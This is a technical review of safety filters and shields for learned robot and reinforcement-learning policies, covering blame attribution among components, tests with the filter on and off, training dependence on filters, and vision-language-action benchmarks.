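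These calculations don't count the policy as a layer, so they assign it no share of the violations. Researchers who study systems with several decision-makers, or "agents", include all of them by calculating how much better the outcome would have been if some had acted well. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares the Shapley value with the simpler approach of improving one agent at a time.

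In one experiment, four agents repeatedly chose between two actions, and the group succeeded only if at least m of them chose action 1. All four always chose action 0. One method assigned blame to each agent according to how much the loss would fall if only that agent improved. With m = 1, any agent could have fixed the problem alone, so this method assigned the full loss to each, for a total of four times the actual loss. With m = 2, no agent could have fixed it alone, so the method assigned no blame to any of them. Shapley values always summed to the actual loss.

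Another experiment is closer to a robot with a filter. One agent steered across a grid with dangerous squares, and a second could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent decided when to override by using a model of the first agent's behaviour, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy. The Shapley value gave the second agent less blame with some incorrect models than with the correct one, even though the correct model let it make the best possible decisions. Tuning a filter to minimise its Shapley share of the blame could therefore make the whole system worse.

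Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic prove that no method of dividing blame among agents can meet all four of these conditions: the blame adds up to the full loss, agents with equal effects get equal blame, agents with no effect get none, and an agent never gets more blame for a change that improves the outcome. They propose a method that satisfies a weaker version of the last condition but distributes less than the full loss.

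In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply the Shapley value to individual accidents. For each time step before a crash, they start from the recorded situation and let some vehicles choose the safest action while the others repeat what they did. From the next step on, every vehicle acts as safely as possible. If the crash no longer happens, the vehicles that changed their actions could have prevented it at that step.

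Niu and colleagues tested their measure of responsibility on three simulated crashes. When a car hit a stationary pedestrian, the car got all the responsibility, and another car driving beside it got none. A vehicle that merged into a truck's path also got all the responsibility. When a car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle, each got half because either could have stopped in time. Many people would probably blame the turning driver more, and Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't include law or convention.

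A vehicle can plausibly repeat its recorded action when another vehicle does something else, but the output of a robot's filter depends on what the policy proposes. If the filter repeated its recorded output, replacing the policy would change nothing, and the policy would never get any responsibility. The calculation therefore has to let each layer process the new input.

Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014), in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, illustrate this problem with three programs that take turns using a shared resource. One program starts too early, while another is still using the resource. If an investigator corrects only the early program's log, the resource's log still shows the early start, and the two logs contradict each other. Their method keeps the part of every log that the mistake couldn't have affected and works out what could have followed. *Program Actions as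 Actual Causes* (2015) mentions a counterexample in which a related method missed some causes because it tracked such effects incompletely.

### Finding the cause of a violation that occurred

Suppose a robot knocks over a glass even though its safety filter was on. The policy may have proposed a dangerous action that the filter missed, or a correction may have made a harmless action dangerous. The controller may have failed to follow a safe command, or the accident may have been unavoidable.

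Investigators can start by replaying the log in a simulator with every component unchanged. If the simulated robot doesn't knock over the glass, the simulator is missing something important, so its results for other scenarios aren't reliable.

The next step is to find the last moment at which the robot could still have avoided the violation. The final action before a collision is often the wrong place to look, since a policy may propose braking when it's already too late. Niu and colleagues use a function Q(s, a, t), which is the probability of a violation within t steps if the robot takes action a in state s and everything afterwards goes as safely as possible:

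Q(s, a, t) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) min_a′ Q(s′, a′, t − 1)

At t = 0, Q is 1 for states in the failure set and 0 for all others. Without randomness, Q is always 0 or 1, and the moment to examine is the last step at which some action still had Q = 0. Call an action "safe" if its Q is 0. The investigator can now test every version of the action at that step:

| Explanation | Raw action | After the filter | Executed action | Recorded motion |
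|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter missed an unsafe proposal | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The filter made a safe proposal unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| A later layer undid the correction | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The robot didn't follow a safe command | Either | Either | Safe | Unsafe |

The third row is easy to overlook if the log contains only the raw and executed actions. For example, a filter might command the hand to retreat from an approaching object at 1.5 metres per second, and a later layer might clip this to 1 metre per second. The filter would then appear to have commanded too slow a retreat.

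When an unsafe action proposed by the policy gets past the safety filter, the logged safety margin shows whether the filter detected the danger. If the margin was negative, the filter detected it but found no adequate correction, or found one too late. If the margin was positive, the investigator can recalculate it using the objects' true positions. A negative result then suggests a sensing error. If the margin is still positive, the filter's safety condition didn't cover the hazard. Tabbara and colleagues describe such a case in their block-stacking task, where the filter enforced the order of the blocks but not collision avoidance. Once two or three blocks were in place, the arm became increasingly likely to hit them.

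Harmful corrections can take effect long after the filter acts. In most of the failures in that task, the filter had pushed the gripper to where it could no longer grasp the block. In a smaller number, it had moved the arm out of the camera's view, which made the filter less effective. If the arm then hits something, the policy may have made an unsafe proposal that the filter missed at the last avoidable step, even though an earlier correction created the situation. Rerunning the episode without that correction tests whether it led to the collision, just as a filter-off episode identifies filter-caused violations in the two-by-two table.

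The rerun shows the total effect of a correction but not how it came about. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect on later decisions from the effect on the surroundings. In a simulated example, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI system's choice at one step, the treatment would have succeeded with 82% probability. The method attributes 45.6% of this effect to the different decisions both would have made afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. For a robot, the same split could distinguish a correction that put the arm in a bad position from one that led the policy to make worse decisions. Applying the method to a single recorded run requires assumptions about how chance would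 have affected the alternative run. A simulator that can replay the same random numbers avoids most of this difficulty.

To find tracking errors, the investigator has to compare the commanded motion with the measured motion. If they differ, the investigator can rerun the episode in simulation, with the robot following the command exactly, to see whether the violation still occurs. If they match and the command should have been safe, the cause may lie outside the robot. For example, someone might have moved the glass.

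A hazard is unavoidable if every available action already has Q = 1 at the start of the episode, as when an object falls onto an arm that has no time to move. An analysis has to check for this before dividing responsibility. Niu and colleagues' method, for example, gives every vehicle a share of zero in an unavoidable crash, so converting the shares into proportions would mean dividing zero by zero.

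Calculating Q exactly is realistic only for small problems. The calculation for the three-vehicle crash took 88 seconds with the road divided into eight locations, and a robot arm has far more possible states. The alternative is to search for a safe sequence of actions in simulation. Finding one proves that the violation was avoidable in that simulation, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it was unavoidable.

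Some hazards also look easier to avoid in hindsight than they were. If a person steps out from behind a shelf and the robot hits them, stopping a second earlier would have prevented the collision, but the robot could not have detected the person then. In that case, it is more useful to ask whether the robot should have been moving so fast near a blind corner.

### When several causes share a violation

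The table of safe and unsafe actions shows where the last safe option disappeared, but a fix elsewhere might also have prevented the violation. Suppose a gripper is 3 centimetres from a glass and the policy proposes moving 4 centimetres towards it. The filter shortens the move to 2 centimetres, which leaves the 1-centimetre margin the filter requires. The controller then overshoots by 1.3 centimetres, and the gripper hits the glass.

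This counts as a tracking error in the table. But if the policy had proposed a move of 1 centimetre, the same overshoot would have left the gripper 0.7 centimetres from the glass. Correcting either the policy or the controller would have prevented the violation, so the Shapley value assigns half of it to each.

Now add a sensor error that makes the glass appear 1.5 centimetres further away than it is. The filter allows a move of 3.5 centimetres, which hits the glass even without an overshoot. Correcting only the sensor doesn't help either, because the overshoot alone still causes a collision. These are the results of rerunning the step with each combination of corrections:

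| Corrected | Does the gripper hit the glass? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes |
| Sensor only | Yes |
| Controller only | Yes |
| Sensor and controller | No |
| Policy, with or without the others | No |

If the investigator considers only the sensor and the controller, neither appears to matter when corrected alone, while the Shapley value gives each a share of one half. The shares were the same in the previous example, where either repair alone was enough, so they don't show that both repairs are necessary here. An investigation should therefore report the result of each rerun as well as the shares.

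If the policy is included, its share is two thirds, and the sensor and the controller get a sixth each. Whether to include it depends on what the designers required of it. Gössler and Aştefănoaei blame a component only if it broke its specification and the violation would not have happened otherwise. The policy did nothing wrong if its specification allows it to propose anything because the filter will correct it, but it is the main cause if it was required to be safe by itself. Logs can't show which requirement applied, so the designers need to write down each component's duties before testing. The method also assumes that violations are impossible when every component meets its specification, so it doesn't cover unavoidable hazards or flawed designs.

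Specifications can also contradict each other. A filter might have to make the hand retreat at 1.5 metres per second while another rule limits its speed to 1 metre per second. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (2023) defines a conflict as a situation where every possible next step breaks at least one of two requirements, and identifies such conflicts to avoid assigning blame unfairly. In this example, neither layer could have complied with both rules, so the fault lies with whoever combined them.

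Investigators often won't know an object's exact weight or the exact amount of friction, and each component's share of the violation may depend on these values. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic deal with uncertainty about the agents' behaviour by giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. If the controller's share is anywhere between 30% and 60%, this rule assigns it 30%. Applying the rule to every component usually leaves part of the violation unassigned, which an incident report can list as undetermined.

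## Do policies trained behind a filter become unsafe without it?

The methods so far take the policy as given. But a filter that is on during training also affects what the policy learns, because the training data never include the consequences of the actions the filter corrects.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 simulated agents and tested each one with the filter on and off. The agents covered 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training method, with ten random seeds for each. Each agent ran 100 test episodes.

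In the main task, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to dock with it by coming within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit on the way falls from about 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. A craft that breaks the limit can still dock if it slows down in time.

The table below covers the two-dimensional version of the task. The filter was a form of model predictive shielding, so it simulated a fallback controller and switched to it when necessary. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an "on-policy" algorithm, meaning it learns from the current policy's own actions.

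| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Steps with a violation per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Filter, learning from corrected actions | 2% | 0% | 90 |

Agents that trained behind the filter without a penalty docked in 92% of episodes with the filter and 34% without it. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it needs the filter to be safe and successful.

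This drop doesn't prove that training behind the filter made the agents worse, because agents that had never trained with a filter showed a similar drop, from 73% to 27%. Neither group was penalized for speeding. Agents that trained without a filter but lost reward for each violation did about equally well in both tests and broke the limit on about one step per episode. Training behind the filter may still have done some harm, since agents that trained that way broke the limit on about 84% of their steps when the filter was off, compared with 45% for agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty.

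In the three-dimensional version, agents with a penalty for interventions succeeded in 89% of episodes with the filter and 92% without it. Comparing this with the fall from 92% to 34% does not show that the penalty removes dependence on the filter, because the two results come from different tasks and, in two dimensions, the penalised agents also got worse without the filter.

A policy can also depend on its filter for safety even if its success rate barely changes without it. With another filter in the two-dimensional task, agents trained without a penalty docked in 85% of episodes with the filter on and 83% with it off. With the filter off, they broke the speed limit on 155 of their 230 steps, on average.

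Even with that filter on, the same agents must often have exceeded the speed limit. Their total reward averaged −22.5, and only the speeding penalty, which Hamilton and colleagues included in every test score, is large enough to explain such a low total. In the group whose success fell from 92% to 34%, total reward with the filter on averaged +2.0, so the filter did enforce the limit for that group.

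### Why some training runs produce dependence and others don't

The seed determines the network's initial weights and the random actions it tries. An agent that starts with gentle thrust may learn to dock slowly and rarely trigger the filter. Another may start with strong thrust, dock successfully because the filter keeps slowing it down, and then learn to thrust even harder. If the reward doesn't penalize interventions, it doesn't discourage this behavior. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that chance determines whether an agent becomes dependent on the filter, and that other seeds would probably have made different agents dependent.

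They support this with the large standard deviation of the success rate, which was 0.47 for the group that succeeded in 34% of episodes without the filter. However, a result that can only be 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the average, and for p = 0.34 this is 0.47. The figure would be the same whether every agent succeeded in about a third of its episodes or a third of the agents always succeeded and the rest never did. To show that dependence varies by seed, a study has to report each agent's results separately.

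The same data contain better evidence that chance matters. The training method with no filter and no penalty appears four times for the two-dimensional task, once for comparison with each filter. As described, the four groups of agents should differ only by chance when the filter is off, but their success rates were 20%, 27%, 37% and 47%. The difference of 7 percentage points between two groups of ten agents in the table above is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

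Dependence on the filter also varied by task. In a pendulum-balancing task, PPO agents that trained behind the filter on their own actions never triggered it in the final tests, and they scored the same without it. The ordinary reward already penalised leaning away from upright, so learning the task included learning to stay within the safe range.

Hamilton and colleagues report less dependence with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which can also learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose. But the SAC agents rarely docked with or without a filter, so their success rate couldn't fall much. Their violations suggest more dependence, because SAC agents trained with a filter but no penalty broke the speed limit on hundreds of steps per episode when the filter was removed.

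### Shields in games and grid worlds

In the docking task, agents trained without a filter had no reason to avoid speeding unless the researchers added a penalty. But if the ordinary reward already penalizes accidents, unfiltered training teaches the policy to avoid them, while filtered training may not.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a two-player version of the game Snake. Their shield calculated the risk of a collision over the next several steps and blocked directions that were too dangerous. In the final experiment, the agent received 100 points for winning and lost 100 for losing. Some shields, which the researchers call "informed", also subtracted 100 points for each blocked action. The strict shield blocked any action with more than a 1% risk, and the permissive shield blocked only those above 50%.

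| Training | Wins in 1,000 games, shield off | Wins in 1,000 games, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive informed shield | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four policies were almost equally good. When it was removed, the policy trained without a shield won 43 fewer times, and the one trained with an ordinary shield won 208 fewer. Here, the policy trained without a shield was clearly the safer of the two when run without one. However, the table has only one result per training method, so it can't show how much the results would change with another seed.

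Könighofer and colleagues explain that an agent behind an ordinary shield never loses points for a collision, so a dangerous move can look as good as a safe one. The informed shields added a penalty but recovered less than half of the lost wins. The researchers suggest this is because the shield penalises a move that could lead to a collision several steps later, so the agent has to learn a less direct connection than it would from an immediate crash.

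Some shields remove unsafe actions from the list before the policy chooses. This affects both learning and logging. Suppose a network gives each of three actions a score, and its probability of choosing an action is proportional to e raised to that score. The shield blocks the first action. Training raises the score of the best allowed action to 2 and lowers the other to −2, but the blocked action stays at 0, because the agent never tries it in this state. If someone then removes the shield, the agent chooses the blocked action with probability

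e⁰ / (e⁰ + e² + e⁻²) ≈ 12%

If the policy meets ten such states in an episode, the probability of choosing a blocked action at least once is 71%. An ordinary log of chosen actions would contain no sign of this, because the shield had already restricted every choice. To measure raw violations with this kind of shield, engineers have to save the network's scores before the shield removes any actions.

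Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested whether agents can learn to do without such a shield. Their agents moved through six simulated grid worlds with incomplete information about their surroundings. In some training runs, the researchers switched the shield off suddenly after 1,000 episodes. In others, they faded it out by applying it with a probability p that fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks, for training runs of 5,000 episodes with at most one violation each:

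| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Even the agents that lost their shield abruptly ended up with half as many violations as those that had never had one. These agents kept learning after losing the shield, whereas Könighofer and colleagues tested theirs without further training, so this result does not necessarily contradict the Snake results. The tasks also gave rewards so rarely that many unshielded agents struggled to learn at all. The shield led agents to the goal more often, which gave them rewards to learn from.

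Removing the shield gradually worked much better than removing it all at once. The agent was occasionally penalized for an unsafe action while the shield still prevented most mistakes, so it could correct its behavior before the shield was gone. Because the shield was still partly active for some of the learning period, the 27 violations during learning don't show how many would occur without it. The five violations afterwards could still be too many for a real robot.

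### How a policy can drift beyond its clipping limits

Plain clipping can produce a similar dependence without any safety filter. Many algorithms use a Gaussian policy, which outputs a mean μ and then draws the action from a normal distribution around it with standard deviation σ. Suppose the software clips actions to the range from −1 to 1, and the reward r depends only on the clipped action. If p(a) is the probability density of drawing action a, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the mean is

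dJ/dμ = ∫ r′(a) p(a) da, for a from −1 to 1

Actions outside the range contribute nothing, because making them slightly larger or smaller doesn't change what the robot does. The further the mean moves beyond the limit, the less information training has for bringing it back. With σ = 0.5, this happens quickly:

| Mean of the policy | Probability of an action inside the range | Expected number inside the range in 2,000 samples |
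|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 16% | 317 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 46 |
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.06 |

At a mean of 3, a batch of 2,000 samples will probably contain no actions inside the range. Ciosek and Whiteson described this problem.

Training can also push the mean outwards. If full thrust is the best action in some state, half of the policy's samples fall short of it when the mean is 1, but only 2% do when the mean is 2. Moving the mean beyond the limit therefore raises the reward. Once the mean is far outside the range, it can wander at random, because the updates from individual samples cancel out only on average, even when every sample earns the same reward.

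The drift does no harm as long as the limit stays in place and full thrust remains the right choice. If the task changes and the robot needs a gentler action, the policy may take a very long time to learn it. If an engineer moves the policy to a robot with wider limits, a mean of 3 that used to produce a command of 1 may produce a command of 3.

In the docking experiments, thrust along each axis was limited to between −1 and 1, so two permitted actions in two dimensions can be at most about 2.8 apart. But the average correction for one group of PPO agents trained on corrected actions was 12.8. These agents were probably proposing thrusts far outside the permitted range, assuming Hamilton and colleagues measured the correction as a distance. The last layer of the PPO networks had no limit on its output. The SAC networks ended in a tanh function, which keeps every output between −1 and 1, and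 the average correction in the matching SAC group was only 0.45.

A tanh layer keeps the output within range, but the output can still get stuck near the edge, where the slope of tanh is almost zero and the network's weights have to change a lot to change the action. Engineers who clip actions instead can log the mean as well as the sampled action and check how much of the distribution lies outside the limits.

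### When a penalty for interventions works

The most obvious remedy is to penalize the policy during training whenever the filter intervenes. Hamilton and colleagues trained eight groups of PPO agents this way in the docking tasks, and the results for all eight show how unreliable this can be. Each filter corrected actions by replacement or projection, and checked whether a state was safe by using a predefined safe set or simulating the fallback.

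| Task and filter | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Steps with a violation per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, replacement, set defined in advance | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| 2D, replacement, simulated fallback | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| 2D, projection, set defined in advance | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| 2D, projection, simulated fallback | 95% | 77% | 156 |
| 3D, replacement, set defined in advance | 94% | 93% | 1 |
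| 3D, replacement, simulated fallback | 89% | 92% | 1 |
| 3D, projection, set defined in advance | 89% | 89% | 6 |
| 3D, projection, simulated fallback | 3% | 0% | 78 |

In four groups, the policies rarely broke the limit when they ran without the filter. In three others, they docked well with the filter on but broke the limit about 150 times per episode with it off, as often as agents trained without a penalty. The last group never learned the task.

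The small penalty for interventions may explain part of this. An agent lost 0.001 points per intervention and at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit, and it earned 1 point for docking. It could trigger the filter 200 times in an episode and lose only 0.2 points. It also earned points for approaching the other craft, and the algorithm gave more weight to points earned sooner. Flying at the speed limit and letting the filter hold it there could therefore earn more than the penalties took away. The three groups that remained dependent on the filter did dock faster with it on, averaging 503 to 605 steps, compared with 678 to 722 for the four that did not remain dependent. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

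They recommend replacement with a set defined in advance, which gave good results in both tasks. They attribute this to replacement intervening only at the last moment, which lets the agent try more actions itself. Projection intervenes earlier and more often, which gives the agent less varied experience.

The type of learning algorithm matters too. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares several filters and ways of learning from them on a simulated drone that had to hover in place despite random disturbances. The agents learned from the raw action, from the raw action with a fixed penalty for each intervention, or from the executed action. The table shows how often the filter still intervened after training, with ten seeds for each combination.

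| Algorithm and filter | Raw action | Raw action with penalty | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, random safe replacement | 23% | 10% | 86% |
| PPO, projection | 47% | 44% | 68% |
| PPO with a fixed list of actions, random safe replacement | 2% | 0% | 82% |
| PPO with a fixed list of actions, projection | 46% | 2% | 74% |
| TD3, random safe replacement | 12% | 13% | 7% |
| TD3, projection | 26% | 26% | 28% |
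| SAC, projection | 52% | 49% | 49% |

On average across the five algorithms tested, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions during training. But most of the benefit in this table comes from PPO, and the penalty made almost no difference for TD3 and SAC.

This may be because the penalty was constant. TD3 and SAC improve the policy by following the slope of the critic's estimate. The work on action aliasing showed that this estimate can be flat outside the safe set, and subtracting the same amount for every unsafe action leaves it flat. PPO compares the results of the actions it sampled, so it can learn that the unpenalized ones did better. A penalty that grows with the correction, such as w‖a_raw − a_exec‖², has a slope that gets steeper as the proposed action moves further from the executed one. This penalty still depends on what the filter corrects, so a policy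 can avoid it by learning the filter's unnecessary corrections along with its useful ones.

All of these intervention rates come from tests with the filter on, so they measure dependence only indirectly. The exception would be a rate of exactly zero, because an episode in which the filter never changes an action would be identical without the filter, given the same random disturbances. The group whose rate rounds to 0% is close to that case, at least for the starting positions in the test. At a rate of 10%, the robot might stay safe without the filter, or it might crash the first time a correction is missing.

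The docking experiments include an example of harmless corrections. Agents trained with a violation penalty but no filter broke the speed limit on about one step per episode when they ran alone. When the researchers added a projection filter, it intervened on 135 of 794 steps (17%). That intervention rate does not show that the agents relied on the filter.

### Intervention budgets

Instead of choosing a penalty by trial and error, engineers can set a budget for interventions and let the training algorithm adjust the penalty. If C is the average total correction per episode and d is the budget, the policy maximises

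reward − λ(C − d)

After each round of training, the algorithm updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η is a small positive step size. The penalty keeps growing while the corrections exceed the budget and shrinks when they fall below it. This would avoid the problem of a penalty that is a hundred times too small, but a budget on the average can still allow a few large and dangerous corrections. The budget may also be impossible to meet if the filter corrects many harmless actions.

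Wang's heating policies with limited corrections are a recent example of this general idea, but Wang never tested them without the barrier filter.

### Learning from the corrected action

Another remedy is to record the filter's action as if the policy had chosen it, so that the policy can learn to imitate the filter's good actions. Whether this works depends largely on the algorithm.

An on-policy algorithm assumes that the current policy produced the actions in its data. If the policy's mean is μ and the filter executes a different action a, the update for a Gaussian policy is proportional to (a − μ)/σ², multiplied by how much better the result was than expected. Suppose μ = 1, σ = 0.2 and the filter executes −1. The factor is then −50, whereas an action one standard deviation from the mean would give 5 or −5. The policy therefore moves sharply towards the filter's safe action if the result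 was better than expected, and just as sharply away from it if the result was worse. PPO limits how far a single update can change the policy, but it doesn't correct the false assumption that the policy produced the action.

The experiments are consistent with this. In all eight docking comparisons, PPO agents trained on corrected actions never docked without the filter. In the pendulum task, they stayed within the safe range for the full 200 steps with the filter on but for only 65 steps on average with it off. By contrast, SAC agents trained on corrected actions kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps whether the filter was on or off.

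In the drone experiments, training on executed actions raised PPO's intervention rate to between 68% and 86%. With TD3 and random replacement, it lowered the rate from 12% to 7%. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend this approach only for off-policy algorithms.

Even when learning from corrected actions works, the data contain only what happened after the correction. The agent learns that the safe action had a good result but not that its original proposal would have had a bad one. Hamilton and colleagues describe a method in which, whenever the filter intervenes, a model estimates the next state and reward that the raw action would have produced. The algorithm then learns from both the real and the estimated outcome. Like the one-step count of raw violations, this method can miss dangers that take several steps to develop. Hamilton and colleagues planned to test it, but none of their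 880 agents used it.

If violations in a simulator are acceptable, the simplest option is to train without a filter and penalise violations. Across the eight docking comparisons, PPO agents trained this way broke the speed limit on only about one step per episode when run without a filter, and had success rates of 68% to 93%. Hamilton and colleagues judged this the most effective method overall. If the agent has to stay safe during training, as it would on real hardware, they recommend using a filter and penalising its interventions.

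### Designing the policy and the filter as a pair

Some engineers intend to keep the filter on permanently, so they train the policy to perform well with it rather than to be safe by itself. Krasowski and colleagues call methods "provably safe" if they guarantee safety in both training and operation, and they stress that the guarantee holds only while the safety function sits between the agent and its environment. Oh and colleagues recommend deploying a policy with the filter it trained with.

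This design can have advantages. In the two-dimensional docking task, agents trained behind the filter without a penalty succeeded in 92% of episodes with the filter on and took 483 steps on average. Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations succeeded in 91% and took 709 steps. The first group docked in about a third fewer steps by relying on the filter to enforce the speed limit. Training those agents to stay well below the speed limit might make them safer without the filter but slower with it, and engineers plan to use them with it.

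Könighofer and colleagues found a larger benefit with a simpler Snake agent. With the shield on during testing, the agent trained with it won 96 of 100 games, and the agent trained without it won 54. In the later experiment with neural networks, the advantage disappeared, and all four policies won between 906 and 925 of 1,000 games with the shield on. The researchers still concluded that a policy trained with a shield needs the shield in operation, because the policy caused more accidents without one.

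If a policy will always run with its filter, a large drop in the filter-off test is not a design failure, but the test can still reveal a problem with the filter. In the three-dimensional docking task, agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations docked in 80% of episodes with the filter off. When Hamilton and colleagues added the projection filter with a simulated fallback, it intervened on every step and success fell to 3%. Agents trained behind this filter did no better with it on. Testing only with the filter on would have made all of these policies look incompetent, although some of them could dock reliably without it.

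## What do tests with the filter on and off show for VLA and imitation-learned policies?

Most VLA policies learn from human demonstrations, and *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* points out that most available demonstrations were recorded without a safety filter. Engineers add the filter after training, so the policy can't have learned to rely on it as some of the spacecraft agents did. Testing such a policy with the filter off measures how well it avoids hazards using only what it learned from the demonstrations. Testing it with the filter on also shows how it handles corrections it never experienced in training.

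### One policy in three studies

The best evidence comes from SafeLIBERO, a benchmark introduced in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that adds obstacles to simulated tabletop tasks. An obstacle, such as a milk carton, stands either near the object the robot has to pick up or directly in the arm's path. The benchmark has 32 scenes with 50 random layouts each, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

At the start of each episode, their filter uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to identify which object is most likely to be in the way. The filter then locates that object and keeps the robot's hand away from it with the two-ellipsoid barrier condition that Huang and colleagues later adopted.

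Two later studies changed parts of it. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, protects the wrist and forearm as well as the hand, and follows the obstacle if it moves. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, treat every object except the policy's current target as an obstacle, and track them all. All three studies used π0.5 as the policy. These are their results with stationary obstacles:

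| Study | Filter | Collisions, filter off | Collisions, filter on | Task success, filter off | Task success, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Hand only, obstacle located once | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal | Rerun of the filter above | 83.4% | 30.8% | 60.0% | 64.9% |
| Agarwal | Hand, wrist and forearm, obstacle tracked | 83.4% | 27.0% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Park and colleagues | Hand only, all non-target objects tracked | 82.3% | 27.4% | 56.4% | 69.3% |

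The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over four groups of tasks and two obstacle positions. The unfiltered collision rates come from separate runs but agree to within about one percentage point. Rerunning the original filter with a different vision-language model also gave a result close to the published one. Without a filter, π0.5 therefore collides in about five of six episodes in these scenes.

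The filter raised task success in most of these tests, which is unusual for a layer that overrides the policy. Hu and colleagues explain that without the filter, the arm often knocks over an obstacle that then hides the target. However, a collision doesn't end the episode, so the robot can still succeed after hitting something. In Agarwal's filter-off episodes, 60% ended in success but only 15% did so without a collision, so in three quarters of the apparent successes the robot disturbed an object unrelated to the task.

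The studies define a collision differently. Park and colleagues count contact with any non-target obstacle. Agarwal counts an episode if the obstacle's movements along the three axes add up to more than 1 millimetre. Harmless nudges probably didn't inflate the filter-off rate much despite this small threshold, because the median disturbance without a filter was 148 millimetres and more than nine in ten exceeded 10 millimetres. When a filter covered the hand, wrist and forearm, the median of the remaining disturbances was 32.5 millimetres.

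All of these rates describe the arm's movement after robosuite's controller has processed the command. Switching the filter off leaves the controller and its clipping in place, so collisions with the filter off must be attributed to the policy and controller together. The benchmark scores collisions, task success and episode length, but not raw actions, how often the controller clipped a command, or how often a motor reached its torque limit.

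The filter also has to model what the controller will do. Hu and colleagues assume that an output of 1 moves the hand at 0.2 metres per second. With robosuite's default scaling, the same output sets a target 5 centimetres ahead 20 times a second, so the hand would move at 1 metre per second if it reached every target. If SafeLIBERO uses that scaling, the filter's model must include the hand's lag, and its predictions would be less accurate for an arm that followed commands more closely.

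### When the obstacle moves

Agarwal also tested six obstacle behaviours: standing still, circling, shuttling back and forth, and moving away by 50, 150 or 300 millimetres. Each condition had 624 episodes with the filter off and 624 with it on, using the same starting states and random seed for the policy. On average, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision from 29.4% to 50.4%. Overall task success hardly changed, at 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it.

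With the filter off, the same network's collision rate ranged from 46% when the obstacle moved 300 millimetres away to 83% when the obstacle stood still. A filter-off rate therefore depends on the scenes as well as the policy, and the rates of two policies are comparable only if both were tested in the same scenes.

Agarwal also recorded whether the robot itself touched the obstacle. The share of episodes with such contact fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. The share in which the obstacle was disturbed without recorded robot contact rose slightly, from 11.8% to 14.1%, calculated by subtracting the contact rate from the overall disturbance rate. One possible cause is an object in the gripper pushing the obstacle, since the filter's ellipsoids cover the arm but not what it carries.

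Park and colleagues tested obstacles that moved for 1.5 seconds during the episode and then stopped. For comparison, they included an idealised version of the older design, which received the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it.

| Group of tasks | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, obstacle position fixed at the start | Collisions, objects tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.5% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
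| Object | 48.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Goal | 90.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% |
| Long | 82.0% | 80.5% | 34.0% |

In two of the four groups, the filter with the outdated position had slightly more collisions than no filter at all. The differences are too small to show that the filter caused harm, but it clearly gave no protection in those groups. It could still have corrected many actions, because it was keeping the robot away from where the obstacle had been. An intervention log from such a filter might look like evidence of an unsafe policy and an effective filter.

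For tracking, the filter has to identify which object the robot is supposed to touch. Park and colleagues get this from the policy's "attention heads", which determine how much weight each part of the image gets. In networks like π0.5, one of these heads consistently gives the most weight to the object the robot is about to approach. If two objects get similar weights, the filter treats everything as an obstacle, including the target.

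Because the filter depends on the policy, an engineer who replaces the policy also changes the filter. A difference between two policies' collisions with the filter on could therefore come from the policy or the filter. The signal may also be weakest when the policy is performing poorly. In 80 episodes of long tasks, Park and colleagues found that attention to the correct object early in the episode predicted success. A randomly chosen success had a higher attention value than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time.

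### Why collisions remain with the filter on

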